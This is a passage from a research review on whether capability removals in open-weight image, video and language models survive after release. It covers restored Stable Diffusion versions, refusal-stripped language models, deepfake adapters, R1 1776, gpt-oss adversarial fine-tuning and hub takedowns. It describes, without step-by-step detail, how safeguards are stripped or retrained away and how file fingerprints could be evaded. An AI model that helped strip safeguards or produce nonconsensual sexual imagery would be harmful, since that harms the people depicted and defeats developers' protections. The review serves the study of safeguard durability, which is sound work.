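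Token filtering did better in its inventors' tests than in the DETER paper. Its inventors found that undoing the stricter version took almost nine times as many tokens as undoing document filtering in a model with 1.8 billion weights. The DETER paper found that it took only about twice as many in a model with 1.03 billion. The difference in model size could contribute to this gap, and so could the amount of text filtered, which Glarou and Jaggi chose so that general performance would be comparable across methods. Nobody has separated the two effects.

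A more consequential disagreement is whether bigger models need a larger or smaller share of their original training to recover the filtered capability. Rathi and Radford found that the share shrinks with model size, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it grows. If the share does grow with size, filtering should protect the largest models best.

Part of the conflict comes from measuring the tokens needed to undo filtering as a share of the training text, which grew with model size in some studies but not in others. Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, increased the training text in proportion to model size. In the DETER paper, the tokens needed to undo filtering stayed nearly constant while the training text grew ninefold, so the share fell to about a twelfth. For the DETER method itself, the number of tokens rose fivefold, but the share still fell from 0.017 to 0.010 percent. The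 protein models all trained on the same 315 billion tokens, so any increase in the tokens needed also increased the share.

Some of the conflict remains, because the number of tokens needed for recovery rose with model size for filtered proteins but not for filtered medicine. Maiwald and colleagues explain that their larger models learned faster but started further behind. The number of tokens clearly rose up to 650 million weights, but between there and 3 billion it may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs at 650 million weights and 14 to 24 at 3 billion, but the larger model uses 4.1 times as much computing per token. Dividing its figures by 4.1 to adjust for this gives 3.4 to 5.9, a range that contains the smaller model's.

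### Data and skill

Training data may cost an attacker more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and they put more hope in the difficulty of obtaining good data. The documents in their attack came from a research project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, thousands of times the cost of the computing. O'Brien's team suggests that a comparable collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that hazardous material might be even harder to assemble.

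In all the experiments above, the researchers already had the removed documents or a ready-made collection on the subject. This is a fair test of the weights, but it leaves out the work of finding the data, which may be an attacker's main difficulty. An attacker might need an expert collection, or a rough set of published papers might do nearly as well. O'Brien and colleagues say that the effect of data quality is not well understood.

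Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that filtering slows or deters people rather than blocking them when the data are public. Maiwald and colleagues still see promise in restricting access to the most sensitive data, because their models learned about each group of viruses mainly from data on that group and did not readily infer it from data on others. If the data were restricted, everyone trying to restore the capability would face the same bottleneck, which the survival formula leaves out, though a person who had the data could still publish a restored model.

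The engineering skill needed to undo a removal is a weaker barrier than it used to be. GovAI lists helping people remove safeguards from biological models as one way coding agents change the risk. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that engineering expertise is a fragile barrier when AI companies are trying to automate AI research. It concludes that once an agent can do the engineering, tamper resistance is mostly a matter of raising the attacker's costs. For a filtered model, those costs would lie mainly in the data, because an agent that can set up and run the training still needs something to train on.

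## What users did after particular open releases

Researchers design laboratory experiments to restore a removed capability, but users of a real release can also keep an older model, switch to a rival one or lose interest. After the release of Stable Diffusion 2.0, the best-documented case, most people who wanted the missing capability seem to have got it from a different model.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

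Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It had trained the model on pictures scraped from the web, including a good deal of pornography, and users were soon generating nudes with it.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 24 November 2022. According to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company had filtered adult content out of the training data with a program from LAION, the organisation that compiled the dataset. The program scored each picture for how likely it was to be unsafe. The model card in Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* gives the cut-off as 0.1 and describes it as conservative. At that setting, the filter discarded many pictures whose scores meant they were probably harmless.

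Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said the company removed nude images from Stable Diffusion's training data to prevent the model from generating images of child abuse. An image model that can draw both children and nudity can combine them, even if it learned them separately. *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022), an article in The Verge, reports that Mostaque told users the company had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw".

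Users complained of censorship, but many were just as angry about losing artists' styles. Prompts naming the digital artist Greg Rutkowski no longer produced pictures like his. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* blamed the company for deleting artists' names from the picture labels. Mostaque denied targeting artists. In The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he attributed the change to a new text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers. The old encoder, from OpenAI, had learned the names of many artists and celebrities, while LAION's replacement had not. If he was right, the loss of styles was a side effect, not a capability removal. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology*, thought it reasonable to assume that the company also wanted to avoid lawsuits.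 Mostaque did not answer when The Verge asked him about this.

Mostaque did not expect the removal to stop determined users. He compared the model to a pizza base that people could add their own ingredients to, and told users who missed the celebrities and artists to fine-tune them back in. He also thought it much easier to add material to a model than to remove it, which is a reason to start with a model that lacks it. On this view, the filter controlled only what Stability AI distributed, and users could decide what to add.

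Users disagreed about how hard it would be to restore the removed capabilities. One told other users not to worry, because somebody would soon train nudity back in and the earlier version could already produce it. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge predicted that only companies could afford the training, and that they would keep the results private and charge for access. According to The Decoder, one online community planned to crowdfund unrestricted models, an arrangement similar to the pooled reward described earlier.

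Stability AI itself was the first to reverse part of the removal. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company admits that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Pictures of buildings and landscapes had improved, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Version 2.1 came out 13 days after 2.0. The company made it by training 2.0 for another 55,000 steps at the old cut-off and then for 155,000 steps at a cut-off of 0.98. About three-quarters of the extra training therefore excluded only pictures that the filter rated almost certainly unsafe.

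Stability AI wrote that the looser filter still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes. That is hard to reconcile with a cut-off of 0.98, which would let through a picture scored at 0.9, but the company gave no figure for how much nudity the new data contained. Gandikota and colleagues compared version 2.0 with ESD, their own erasure method, and found that version 2.0 had not completely lost the ability to generate nudity.

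### Restored models and older ones

In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues counted altered models and pictures on a large hub for image models. They compared three Stable Diffusion families: 1.x, which had no effective filtering; 2.x (2.0 and 2.1); and SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. The table's counts of other models are calculated from the ratios they report. The last column totals the results of three searches for sexual images, so it may count the same picture more than once.

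| Family | Models tagged as sexual | Other models | Search results for sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | about 75,700 | more than 179,345 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | about 930 | 128 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | about 27,600 | more than 300,000 |

People made 186 models to restore the capability to 2.x. Under the best-shot rule, one good restoration would have been enough for everybody. But the searches found only 128 sexual images for the whole 2.x family, so either none of the 186 models was good enough or few people wanted a restored 2.x when they could use 1.5.

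The table seems to show that the filter cut sexual use about two-hundredfold, but most of that gap has another source. People also made about 81 times as many non-sexual models from 1.x as from 2.x. For every 100 non-sexual models, there were 49 sexual ones for 1.x and 20 for 2.x, a ratio of about 2.45. Multiplying the two gives

81 × 2.45 ≈ 199,

which is the whole gap. If the people who built on 2.x had made sexual models at the same rate as those who built on 1.x, there would have been about 456 of them instead of 186. The rest of the gap exists because so few people built on 2.x for any purpose.

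The filter may also have driven some users away from Stable Diffusion 2.0, since it made the model worse at drawing people and frustrated anyone who wanted nudes. One user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues said the community had abandoned 2.0 because it couldn't generate sexual content. But the new encoder also broke familiar prompts, and existing adapters for 1.5 did not fit the new model. Kamachee and colleagues describe the link between filtering and less sexual use as an association, and note that changes in architecture and community preferences may have contributed.

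It is less clear whether the 19,015 sexual models for SDXL restored a capability that had been removed. Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI had gone back to training on sexual images, partly because people used SDXL so heavily to make them, but a filtered model that users had successfully restored would be used heavily too. The hub's chief executive believed Stability AI had filtered SDXL and blamed the filter for the model's badly drawn bodies, according to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*. Stability AI's technical report on SDXL did not give details about sexual content in the training data.

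This disagreement changes the estimated share of restorations among the three families' 56,276 sexual models from 0.3 percent, if only those for 2.x count, to 34 percent, if those for SDXL count too. About 66 percent were for 1.x, which had never lost the capability. These shares cover models published on one hub and don't measure how many people used each model.

Other figures suggest that many users never moved to 2.x. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face two and a half years after 2.0 came out, though one user or program can download a model repeatedly. In *ImageGem* (2025), a dataset of adapters and pictures screened for safety, 41 percent of the adapters were for version 1.5, 31 percent for a retrained model derived from SDXL, 12 percent for SDXL itself and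 9 percent for Flux.1. That leaves 7 percent for 33 other base models, so 2.x can't have had many adapters even for harmless uses. The SDXL derivative's large share also shows that many people can build on one group's retraining.

Sexual use of Stable Diffusion 2.x was low, and Kamachee and colleagues call the Stable Diffusion models a notable success story for data filtering. But the counts provide no evidence that the filter reduced the total amount of sexual material people made, because the unfiltered version had already been public for three months when 2.x came out and stayed available.

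The evidence better fits their argument that early release decisions have lasting effects, because the first widely available models set users' expectations and shape what gets built afterwards. Users stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5 for years. By that reasoning, filtering would have done the most good in August 2022, when people who wanted the missing capability had no earlier version to go back to.

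### Stable Diffusion 3

Stability AI filtered its training data again for Stable Diffusion 3. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the company's paper on the model, describes using detection programs to remove explicit images. The company released a version called SD3 Medium on 12 June 2024. Users immediately filled a forum with its pictures of mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies, and many of them blamed the filter.

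404 Media could not confirm that explanation, and Stability AI did not respond to its request for comment. Stability AI's *License Update*, published that July, traced the main problems to body poses and words that were too rare in the training data. An overly strict filter could cause that shortage, as it had with 2.0, but so could the way the company collected its pictures. The hub's chief executive argued that what a model learns about one part of the body affects how it draws the others, so leaving out genitals makes the fingers look wrong. Nobody in these exchanges offered an experiment to test this theory.

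A dispute over the licence then made it impossible to tell how users would have responded to the filter alone. On 17 June, five days after the release, the hub temporarily banned all SD3 models and any model trained on SD3's pictures. The hub's chief executive feared that a future owner of Stability AI could use the licence to demand money from people who had built on the model, or force them to take their work down. A hobbyist who had restored nudity to SD3 that week could not have shared it there, so any shortage of restored versions from that period is weak evidence of how hard they were to make.

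Stability AI relaxed the licence in July. It made the model free for businesses with revenues of up to $1 million and promised not to ask lawful users to delete models they had derived from it. In October 2024 it released a replacement, Stable Diffusion 3.5. The company's announcement, *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, describes the model as designed for easy fine-tuning but doesn't mention whether the company had kept the filter. Meanwhile, the hub and two other makers of image software had started a joint effort to develop openly licensed models. This was also substitution, but on a much larger scale than going back to version 1.5.

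### A filtered model that people used anyway

Filtering training data doesn't always deter people from using a video model for sexual content. Alibaba reported that it had scored all of Wan 2.1's training data for sexual content and filtered out inappropriate material, but Kamachee and colleagues found that Wan 2.x was one of the leading open-weight models for sexual video. Among ten model families, it accounted for 40 percent of search results on three sexual forums and 16 percent on three general ones. On the hub and an archive of its models, it accounted for 62 percent of sexual models and 41 percent of others.

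Either Alibaba's filter missed a great deal or users trained the capability back in. The second explanation is plausible because the hub has thousands of adapters that improve video models or specialise them for sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the filter does not seem to have been a strong safeguard, but Alibaba described it in one sentence and did not reply when they asked for details. Testing the original weights without adapters would help to show which explanation is right.

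If users did restore Wan's ability to make sexual videos, the availability of substitutes might explain why they treated it so differently from Stable Diffusion 2.0. People who wanted sexual pictures in 2022 already had version 1.5, but those who wanted sexual videos in 2025 may have found the other open-weight models noticeably worse, which would have made Wan worth retraining.

### FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs filtered nude and pornographic pictures and known child abuse material out of FLUX.2's training data, then fine-tuned the model to suppress sexual images. It had already done both with an earlier image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, according to NVIDIA's model description.

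The 77 to 98 percent reduction in successful attacks measures the effect of the suppression, not the filter. It compares the finished models with checkpoints, copies saved earlier in development, which the developer had presumably trained on the same filtered data. Cinder, an outside company, tested the models before each of the five releases, and human reviewers judged the pictures. The attacks included disguised prompts and requests to undress somebody in an uploaded photograph. The small models, which the developer expects people to run most on their own computers, had the fewest failures.

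Cinder ran the same tests on other companies' open-weight models. FLUX.2 failed less than a tenth as often as popular rivals, including models from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. This is good evidence that the safeguards resist prompts, but anyone frustrated by FLUX.2 can switch to one of several rivals without retraining anything.

The company acknowledges that its evaluation did not cover fine-tuning or adapters, so the evaluation does not show whether even an ordinary portrait adapter would accidentally weaken the suppression. Judging by the language-model experiments, the data filter should hold up better, but nobody outside the company can test the two measures separately without an unsuppressed copy.

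Black Forest Labs did not publish a count of altered versions of FLUX.2, so we can't tell from its account how many restore what it removed. If users treat the model like its predecessor, they will build on it. Flux.1-dev had 1.1 million monthly downloads by May 2025, according to Hawkins and colleagues, but adapters for Flux.1-dev can't show whether FLUX.2's safeguards last.

Black Forest Labs also relies on measures other than changes to the weights. It asks websites to take down models that break its rules, and expects moderation on model hubs to limit the spread of malicious versions. For FLUX.1 Kontext, it reserved the right to check at random whether known deployers were using the required filters or reviewing pictures by hand. It can check a business with a public website this way, but not a person generating pictures at home.

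### DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the language model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 often avoided questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, or answered them with official positions. On 18 February, the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a retrained version meant to answer such questions directly.

Perplexity had experts list about 300 censored topics, then trained a classifier to find questions about them among the user questions it had permission to train on. This search produced 40,000 prompts in several languages, and the company fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to them. It tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 questions about sensitive subjects, with human reviewers and other language models judging whether each answer evaded the question or gave a sanitised account. Perplexity reported that the model engaged with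 these subjects and did about as well as the original R1 on mathematics and reasoning.

R1's evasions were closer to refusal training than to a capability removal, because the model had probably learned about the forbidden subjects before DeepSeek taught it to avoid them. The case is therefore better evidence about users' motives than about how hard it is to recover a removed capability. R1 has 671 billion weights, too many for almost any hobbyist to retrain, but Perplexity had the equipment, and once it published its version, nobody else had to repeat the work. Perplexity had good reasons to publish, since it wanted to use the model in its own products and could expect praise for opposing censorship. It named its version R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

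Perplexity chose both the topics it trained on and the questions it tested, so the evaluation may have missed evasions on subjects its experts hadn't thought of. Testing whether a model answers also doesn't measure whether its answers are accurate.

Users had much less reason to restore the biology knowledge missing from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI ran a worst-case study in which it tried to undo both the model's data filtering and its refusal training. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen kinds of output, to make gpt-oss comply with dangerous requests. It then trained one version on difficult biology tasks and gave it a web browser, and trained another to solve hacking challenges.

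Both versions performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its threshold for high risk in biology and hacking. OpenAI used this result and the biology version's small lead over existing open-weight models in deciding to release the model.

The biology result is harder to interpret because the model had a browser and could look up facts it never learned. This setup is realistic, since an attacker could also connect a model to the web, but the study therefore measured how dangerous the whole system could become rather than how much of the filtered knowledge had returned to the weights. The comparison also dates from August 2025, and better open-weight models and training methods could change its result.

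OpenAI and Black Forest Labs both judged their releases partly by comparing them with models people could already download. This makes sense for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the others. Kamachee and colleagues similarly object that the claim that safeguards are pointless once unsafe models are public is a pretext for a race to the bottom.

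The table lists these releases. It includes DeepSeek-R1 for comparison, although its developer had probably hidden the capability rather than removed it.

| Release | What was removed, and how | Who wanted it back | What returned | How soon | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Nudity, by data filtering | People making sexual images; others who wanted better human figures | Better figures in version 2.1; 186 sexual models for 2.x, which people used little | 13 days for 2.1; unknown for the sexual models | Good on use at one hub; weak on causes |
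| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Explicit images, by data filtering | Probably the same groups | Unknown; the developer released a replacement | Four months for the replacement | Poor, because of the licence dispute |
| Wan 2.1 | Sexual content, by data filtering of unknown strictness | People making sexual videos | Heavy sexual use, though the filter may never have worked | By late 2025 | Good on use; none on whether users restored anything |
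| FLUX.2 | Nudity and sexual images of real people and children, by data filtering and suppression | Probably people making sexual images | Unknown | Unknown | Good on prompts; none on fine-tuning |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Direct answers on censored subjects, by training | Perplexity and critics of censorship | Direct answers | 29 days | The restorer's own tests |
| gpt-oss | Some hazardous biology, by data filtering; compliance with dangerous requests, by refusal training | OpenAI's testers; possibly people intending harm | Compliance and greater capability, in private copies | Before release | Detailed on what is possible; none on what users did |

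### The missing denominator

None of these studies gives the share of capability removals that users later undid. Developers don't publish enough to compile the list of removals this would require, including those that attracted no attention. Kamachee and colleagues searched the English-language documents for ten popular open-weight video models and wrote to all the developers. The developers of only two models claimed to have filtered sexual material out of the training data, one of them only by email. None reported trying to suppress it after training. Some developers of the other eight models may have removed something without mentioning it, or described the removal in another language.

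Researchers would also have to define what counts as undoing a removal. Stable Diffusion 2.0 has 186 models tagged as sexual, but a tag shows only what the uploader says a model is for. Users could be said to have undone the removal as soon as one altered model could draw a convincing nude, or never to have really undone it, because almost everyone used other models. A useful study would choose releases before their outcomes were known, then test the most popular altered versions of each after fixed periods.

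Famous cases probably overstate how often users undo removals, because a removal that nobody minds rarely makes the news. Perplexity announced R1 1776, for example, but nobody has a reason to announce that a model still can't draw a particular cartoon character. Suppose, for illustration, that developers make 100 removals and users undo 20 of them. If journalists and researchers write about half of those 20 but only one in 20 of the other 80, they cover 14 cases, 10 of which users undid. A reader would see a failure rate of 71 percent when the true rate was 20 percent.

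The bias can run the other way for capabilities such as dangerous biology, which people would restore in secret.

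## Counts of altered models on public hubs and the effect of takedowns

Researchers can search model hubs and count what people have uploaded, which gives a wider view than the history of single releases. Surveys have found tens of thousands of altered models this way. Most were altered to remove refusals, add a particular person's face or strengthen an existing ability. The surveys identify hardly any in which somebody restored a capability that a developer had removed. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how altered models spread, and of what happens when a hub deletes them, than of whether capability removals last.

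### Language models without refusals

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for language models that someone had deliberately altered to remove refusals. Searches by keyword and through the pages of known producers found 17,727 candidates published between January 2024 and early March 2026. A language model sorted these into 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets, and rejected the other 30 percent as false matches. No person checked the sorting, so its error rate is unknown.

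None of this shows anyone restoring a removed capability, because removing refusals only exposes capabilities the model already had. If a developer had filtered virology out of the training data, the altered model wouldn't refuse questions about viruses, but it would answer them poorly. The label also doesn't guarantee that the alteration worked. 10a Labs cite an earlier survey of 8,608 such models by Sokhansanj (2025), in which the models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests.

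Producers published about 89 original altered models a month until November 2025, when somebody released a program that automated the work. Over the next four and a half months the rate was about 338 a month, and the number of accounts that had published at least one rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. Lack of skill had limited producers in general, and the program eased that limit for all of them at once, much as the darknet argument predicts. But the program explains only part of the increase. It accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026, or about 183 a month, which leaves 155 a month from other methods, still well above the earlier total of 89. Some of those 155 may also have been made with the program, since 21 percent of all originals carry no sign of how their makers altered them.

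Even if one good altered version is enough for everybody, somebody has to alter each new release afresh, which partly explains why the count reached 3,471. One producer covered 72 families of base model in 79 days. Producers also favor popular models. Models from China, mostly Alibaba's Qwen family, rose from 1 percent of new altered models in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, which 10a Labs attributes to how widely people use Qwen.

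Users draw on only a small part of this supply. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend a model without refusals, and 30 percent of them run on a single family of models. New projects began to multiply in mid-2025, about when a service that made models easy to install matured and months before the automated program appeared. For these users, easy installation seems to have mattered more than the number of altered models available.

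### Image models built for prohibited content

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hubs for image models that their makers openly advertised for content that hubs forbid or restrict. They searched with 99 keywords taken from the hubs' rules, had a language model read the descriptions of the results, and found 23,947 such models published up to the end of May 2026. Two experts checked a random sample of 500 and found about 88 percent of the automatic labels correct.

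The total overstates the number of distinct models because the team counted every version and every copy separately. At least 9,760 were copies that one hub mirrored from another, which leaves at most 14,187 first uploads. The total also includes many models that broke no rule where their makers published them, because a model qualified if it served a purpose that any of seven hubs prohibited or restricted. The largest subcategory, sexualised poses, covers 17,499 models, and only three of the seven hubs restrict it.

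Adapters make up 22,806 of the 23,947, or 95 percent. This high share has little to do with prohibited content in particular, because people generally prefer to alter image models this way. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on everything published on the most active hub for altered image models, and 221,304 of its 231,252 models, or 96 percent, were adapters. Wang and colleagues could identify only 211 merges, but they relied on what uploaders disclosed, so the true number may be much higher.

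Wang and colleagues checked whether the altered models worked as described by testing 170 of them, and 18 of the base models they came from, on 34 prompts covering every kind of prohibited content. Another AI model rated each image's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07, while the altered models averaged 3.12 across all prompts and 3.42 on prompts in the category each was built for.

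A rise of 0.35 suggests that many altered models got better at something the base model could already do. But the base models' average covers all the prompts, while the 3.42 covers only the matching ones, so part of the gap may come from the difference in prompts. An average over so many categories could also hide a few in which the base model could do almost nothing and the altered model did well.

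The base models may themselves be restorations. Of the 22,135 altered models that name their base, 57 percent build on two families that other people had already retrained from SDXL. Whether Stability AI filtered sexual images out of SDXL's training data is disputed. If it did, those retrained families may have restored the ability to generate such images, and every adapter built on them would inherit it. A couple of restorations would then have served more than 12,000 later models, as the best-shot rule predicts, but the survey would still show only a small difference between each adapter and its base.

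### Adapters for real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* counted 34,439 models on the same image hub that Wagner and Cetinic studied that uploaders had tagged as depicting a celebrity. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Wagner and Cetinic used the hub's own flag for identifiable people and counted 33,804 adapters, 15 percent of the hub's total. In a smaller set that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 96 percent of such models depicted women.

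The counts don't distinguish adapters that restore a celebrity whom a developer had erased from adapters that add somebody the base model never learned. Many must be additions, since some of the people depicted were minor internet personalities, one with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making either kind takes the same work. Some uploaders reported using as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial gave a training time of 15 minutes. Photographs of famous people are easy to find, so erasing a famous face from a model gives very little protection once anyone wants it back.

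Newer methods don't need an adapter for each person, because current general-purpose models can work from a single photograph. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from one anonymous forum over 41 days in early 2026. Their automated classifier, which was right on 88 of 100 test images, classified 56 percent as showing people who weren't celebrities. Most of these victims would be no safer if every hub deleted every adapter of a named person.

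### Requests and payments

People who can't alter a model can ask somebody else to do it. The image hub let users offer rewards for work they wanted done. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) analysed 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. The most common requests were for adapters (2,984). Adult content accounted for 48 percent of all requests, and by September 2024 it accounted for more than half of each week's. Requesters paid out on 84 percent of all requests.

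The payments were small, averaging $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for the rest. They totaled about $27,300, not counting payments that users arranged privately. The 2,000 users in the earlier example, who each gave $5 towards a single restoration, would have raised $10,000, more than a third of that total. Hawkins and colleagues found that the makers of celebrity models had received only about $1,500 in tips, or roughly a hundredth of a cent per download. Either a few dollars cover the cost of the work, or most people do it for reasons other than money.

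A few sellers operate on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues traced 668 models to one group that offered 649 characters and art styles on commission and displayed 914 completed orders. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a language model without refusals for its own paid service. Other people then repackaged that model 73 times on Hugging Face, making it available for free.

Unpaid requests were filled much less often. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) covers 165 days of a long-running discussion on an anonymous forum in 2025. Users asked for fake intimate images 17,702 times, and only 62 requests, or 0.4 percent, drew a reply that supplied anything. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers could count only direct replies, but most people who asked without offering anything in return still got nothing.

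Some forum users learned to generate images themselves. Among the forum's few named users, 71 began posting generated images during the study, and 40 of them had earlier exchanged posts with someone who taught others. In the survival formula, teaching moves people from the large group who only want an altered model into *N*, the group who might make one.

### What happened after one hub tightened its rules

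The image hub banned paid requests to depict real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. The hub tightened its content rules more generally on 23 April 2025, and in May it banned all models of real people. Researchers have since looked for the effects of these changes.

In Wang and colleagues' survey, more models date from April 2025 than from any other month, and 62 percent of that month's models were on an archive that collects models from other hubs. Nearly four-fifths of those arrived on 24 April, the day after the rules changed. Wang and colleagues call this a migration, but everything they found on the archive was a copy, so a single bulk import could have caused the spike without any maker deciding to move. Either way, these models had a second listing within a day of the rule change.

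New uploads of prohibited models to the image hub itself hardly changed, with 451 in April and 446 in May. Most of the surveyed models fall into a subcategory that this hub never restricted, so their makers had no reason to stop, and the flat count doesn't show that the new rules failed. The count also includes only models the researchers could still find when they collected the data, so it would miss any that the hub promptly deleted for breaking the new rules.

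The archive still offered 997 models that had disappeared from the image hub after a ban. These were 12 percent of the archive's 8,318 models and about 4 percent of all the models in the survey. Cui and colleagues report a higher figure for adult models shared on the forum they studied. Almost all the links led to one archive, and the original hub had deleted 63 percent of those models at least once.

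Neither percentage measures how often a takedown fails. To measure that, a researcher would need

survivors / (survivors + models that vanished),

where both groups consist of models that a hub had deleted. Wang and colleagues started from an archive's holdings, and Cui and colleagues from links that still worked. Both methods find survivors and miss everything that vanished. If an archive held 1,000 deleted models, the failure rate would be 100 percent if the hub had deleted 1,000 and 10 percent if it had deleted 10,000.

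Researchers had counted the image hub's models of real people before it banned them, which allows a rough estimate of how many reappeared elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025) reports that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The image hub had about 34,000 at the start of 2025, so roughly 15 percent reappeared on Hugging Face, or less if the total had grown by May. The estimate leaves out copies on archives, in private groups and on people's own computers. It also counts models rather than downloads, and people presumably saved the popular ones first.

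By May 2026, Wang and colleagues could find only 935 models of real people across all eight hubs. This doesn't show that the number collapsed from 34,000, because they searched for keywords describing kinds of content, and an adapter for a celebrity usually carries just the celebrity's name. On Hugging Face they found 621 prohibited models of all kinds, far fewer than the 5,000 that 404 Media had reported the year before. Hugging Face may have deleted most of the 5,000, or the search may have missed them.

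If a researcher's automated search can't find a model, an ordinary user may struggle to find it too. One member of the forum that Medeiros and colleagues studied complained that people had to make new celebrity adapters privately, and that adapters for two particular women could not be found. Mentions of models and other resources on the forum rose briefly in July and August 2025, which the researchers link to the ban. Their data begin in June, after the ban, so the rise can't be compared with activity before it. But the complaint fits the prediction, drawn from Napster, that takedowns make altered models harder to find.

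### How much leverage hosts have

Three accounts made 52 percent of the 8,164 repackaged language models that 10a Labs counted. Repackaging matters because most people can't run a large model until someone compresses it. Acting against a few repackagers would therefore be a more effective way to reduce the supply than pursuing more than a thousand producers, 61 percent of whom had published only one altered model.

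One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 compressed models it had published. 10a Labs state that copies persist elsewhere but give no count, so the effect of the removal is unknown. At least 1,011 accounts were repackaging these models, and any of the others could take over repackaging the most popular ones. Removing the big repackagers would also hurt people who don't use altered models. Another of the three, for example, converts almost every model it finds, and models without refusals are a small part of its more than 26,000 models.

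The image archive also depends on other hosts, because it mainly lists links. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the linked files to 942 collections on Hugging Face, which 424 accounts had uploaded. Hugging Face could delete those files, but it relies heavily on users to report violations, and 80 percent of the collections had no description or an empty one, so visitors to those would have little idea what there was to report.

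Wang and colleagues propose that hubs share digital fingerprints of the files they ban, so that a model deleted from one hub can't reappear unchanged on another. This should work against bulk copying, in which people re-upload the same file. Someone trying to evade the check could save the model at a different precision, which changes the file and therefore its fingerprint.

Hosts seem to do better when they stop a model before anyone can download it. On the image hub, Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors. The hub reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material and removing five to ten such models a month. Over the same period it hosted tens of thousands of models of real adults, because its rules then restricted the sample pictures uploaders displayed, not what a model could produce. The difference suggests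 that a hub's choice of what to prohibit mattered at least as much as its ability to enforce its rules. Screening was not complete everywhere, however, since Wang and colleagues later labelled 1,105 models across the eight hubs as sexualising minors.

### Payment firms and laws

Pressure from payment firms caused much of the change on the image hub. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (2025) reports that the hub first restricted some adult content and depictions of real people to satisfy its payment processor, which cut it off in May 2025 anyway. The hub then removed all models of real people, calling this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and also citing new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) reports that a second hub, also under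 pressure from payment firms, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models that summer.

Payment firms can change a hub's rules within weeks, but it is less certain that they reduce the use of altered models. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reviews earlier research on cutting off money for harmful content and finds that doing so deters little, because sites and creators switch to other sources of income, including cryptocurrency. The pressure also works only on hosts that sell something. People who swap adapters for free on a forum have no payments to lose, and the tips on the image hub suggest that most makers earned little there anyway.

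Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study is the best available test of a law, though it concerns images rather than models. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later a large website for such images closed after a service provider dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured activity on three other forums. For each section devoted to fake images, they estimated what would have happened otherwise from a weighted mix of the same forum's other adult sections that had followed the same trend before the vote.

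| Forum section | Posts per week, compared with the estimate | Larger break from trend than in every comparison section? |
|---|---|---|
| Forum A, fakes and AI images | +737 | Yes |
| Forum B, AI-generated | +103 | Yes |
| Forum B, fakes | +17 | No |
| Forum B, celebrities | −65 | No |
| Anonymous forum, requests | +3,294 | Yes |

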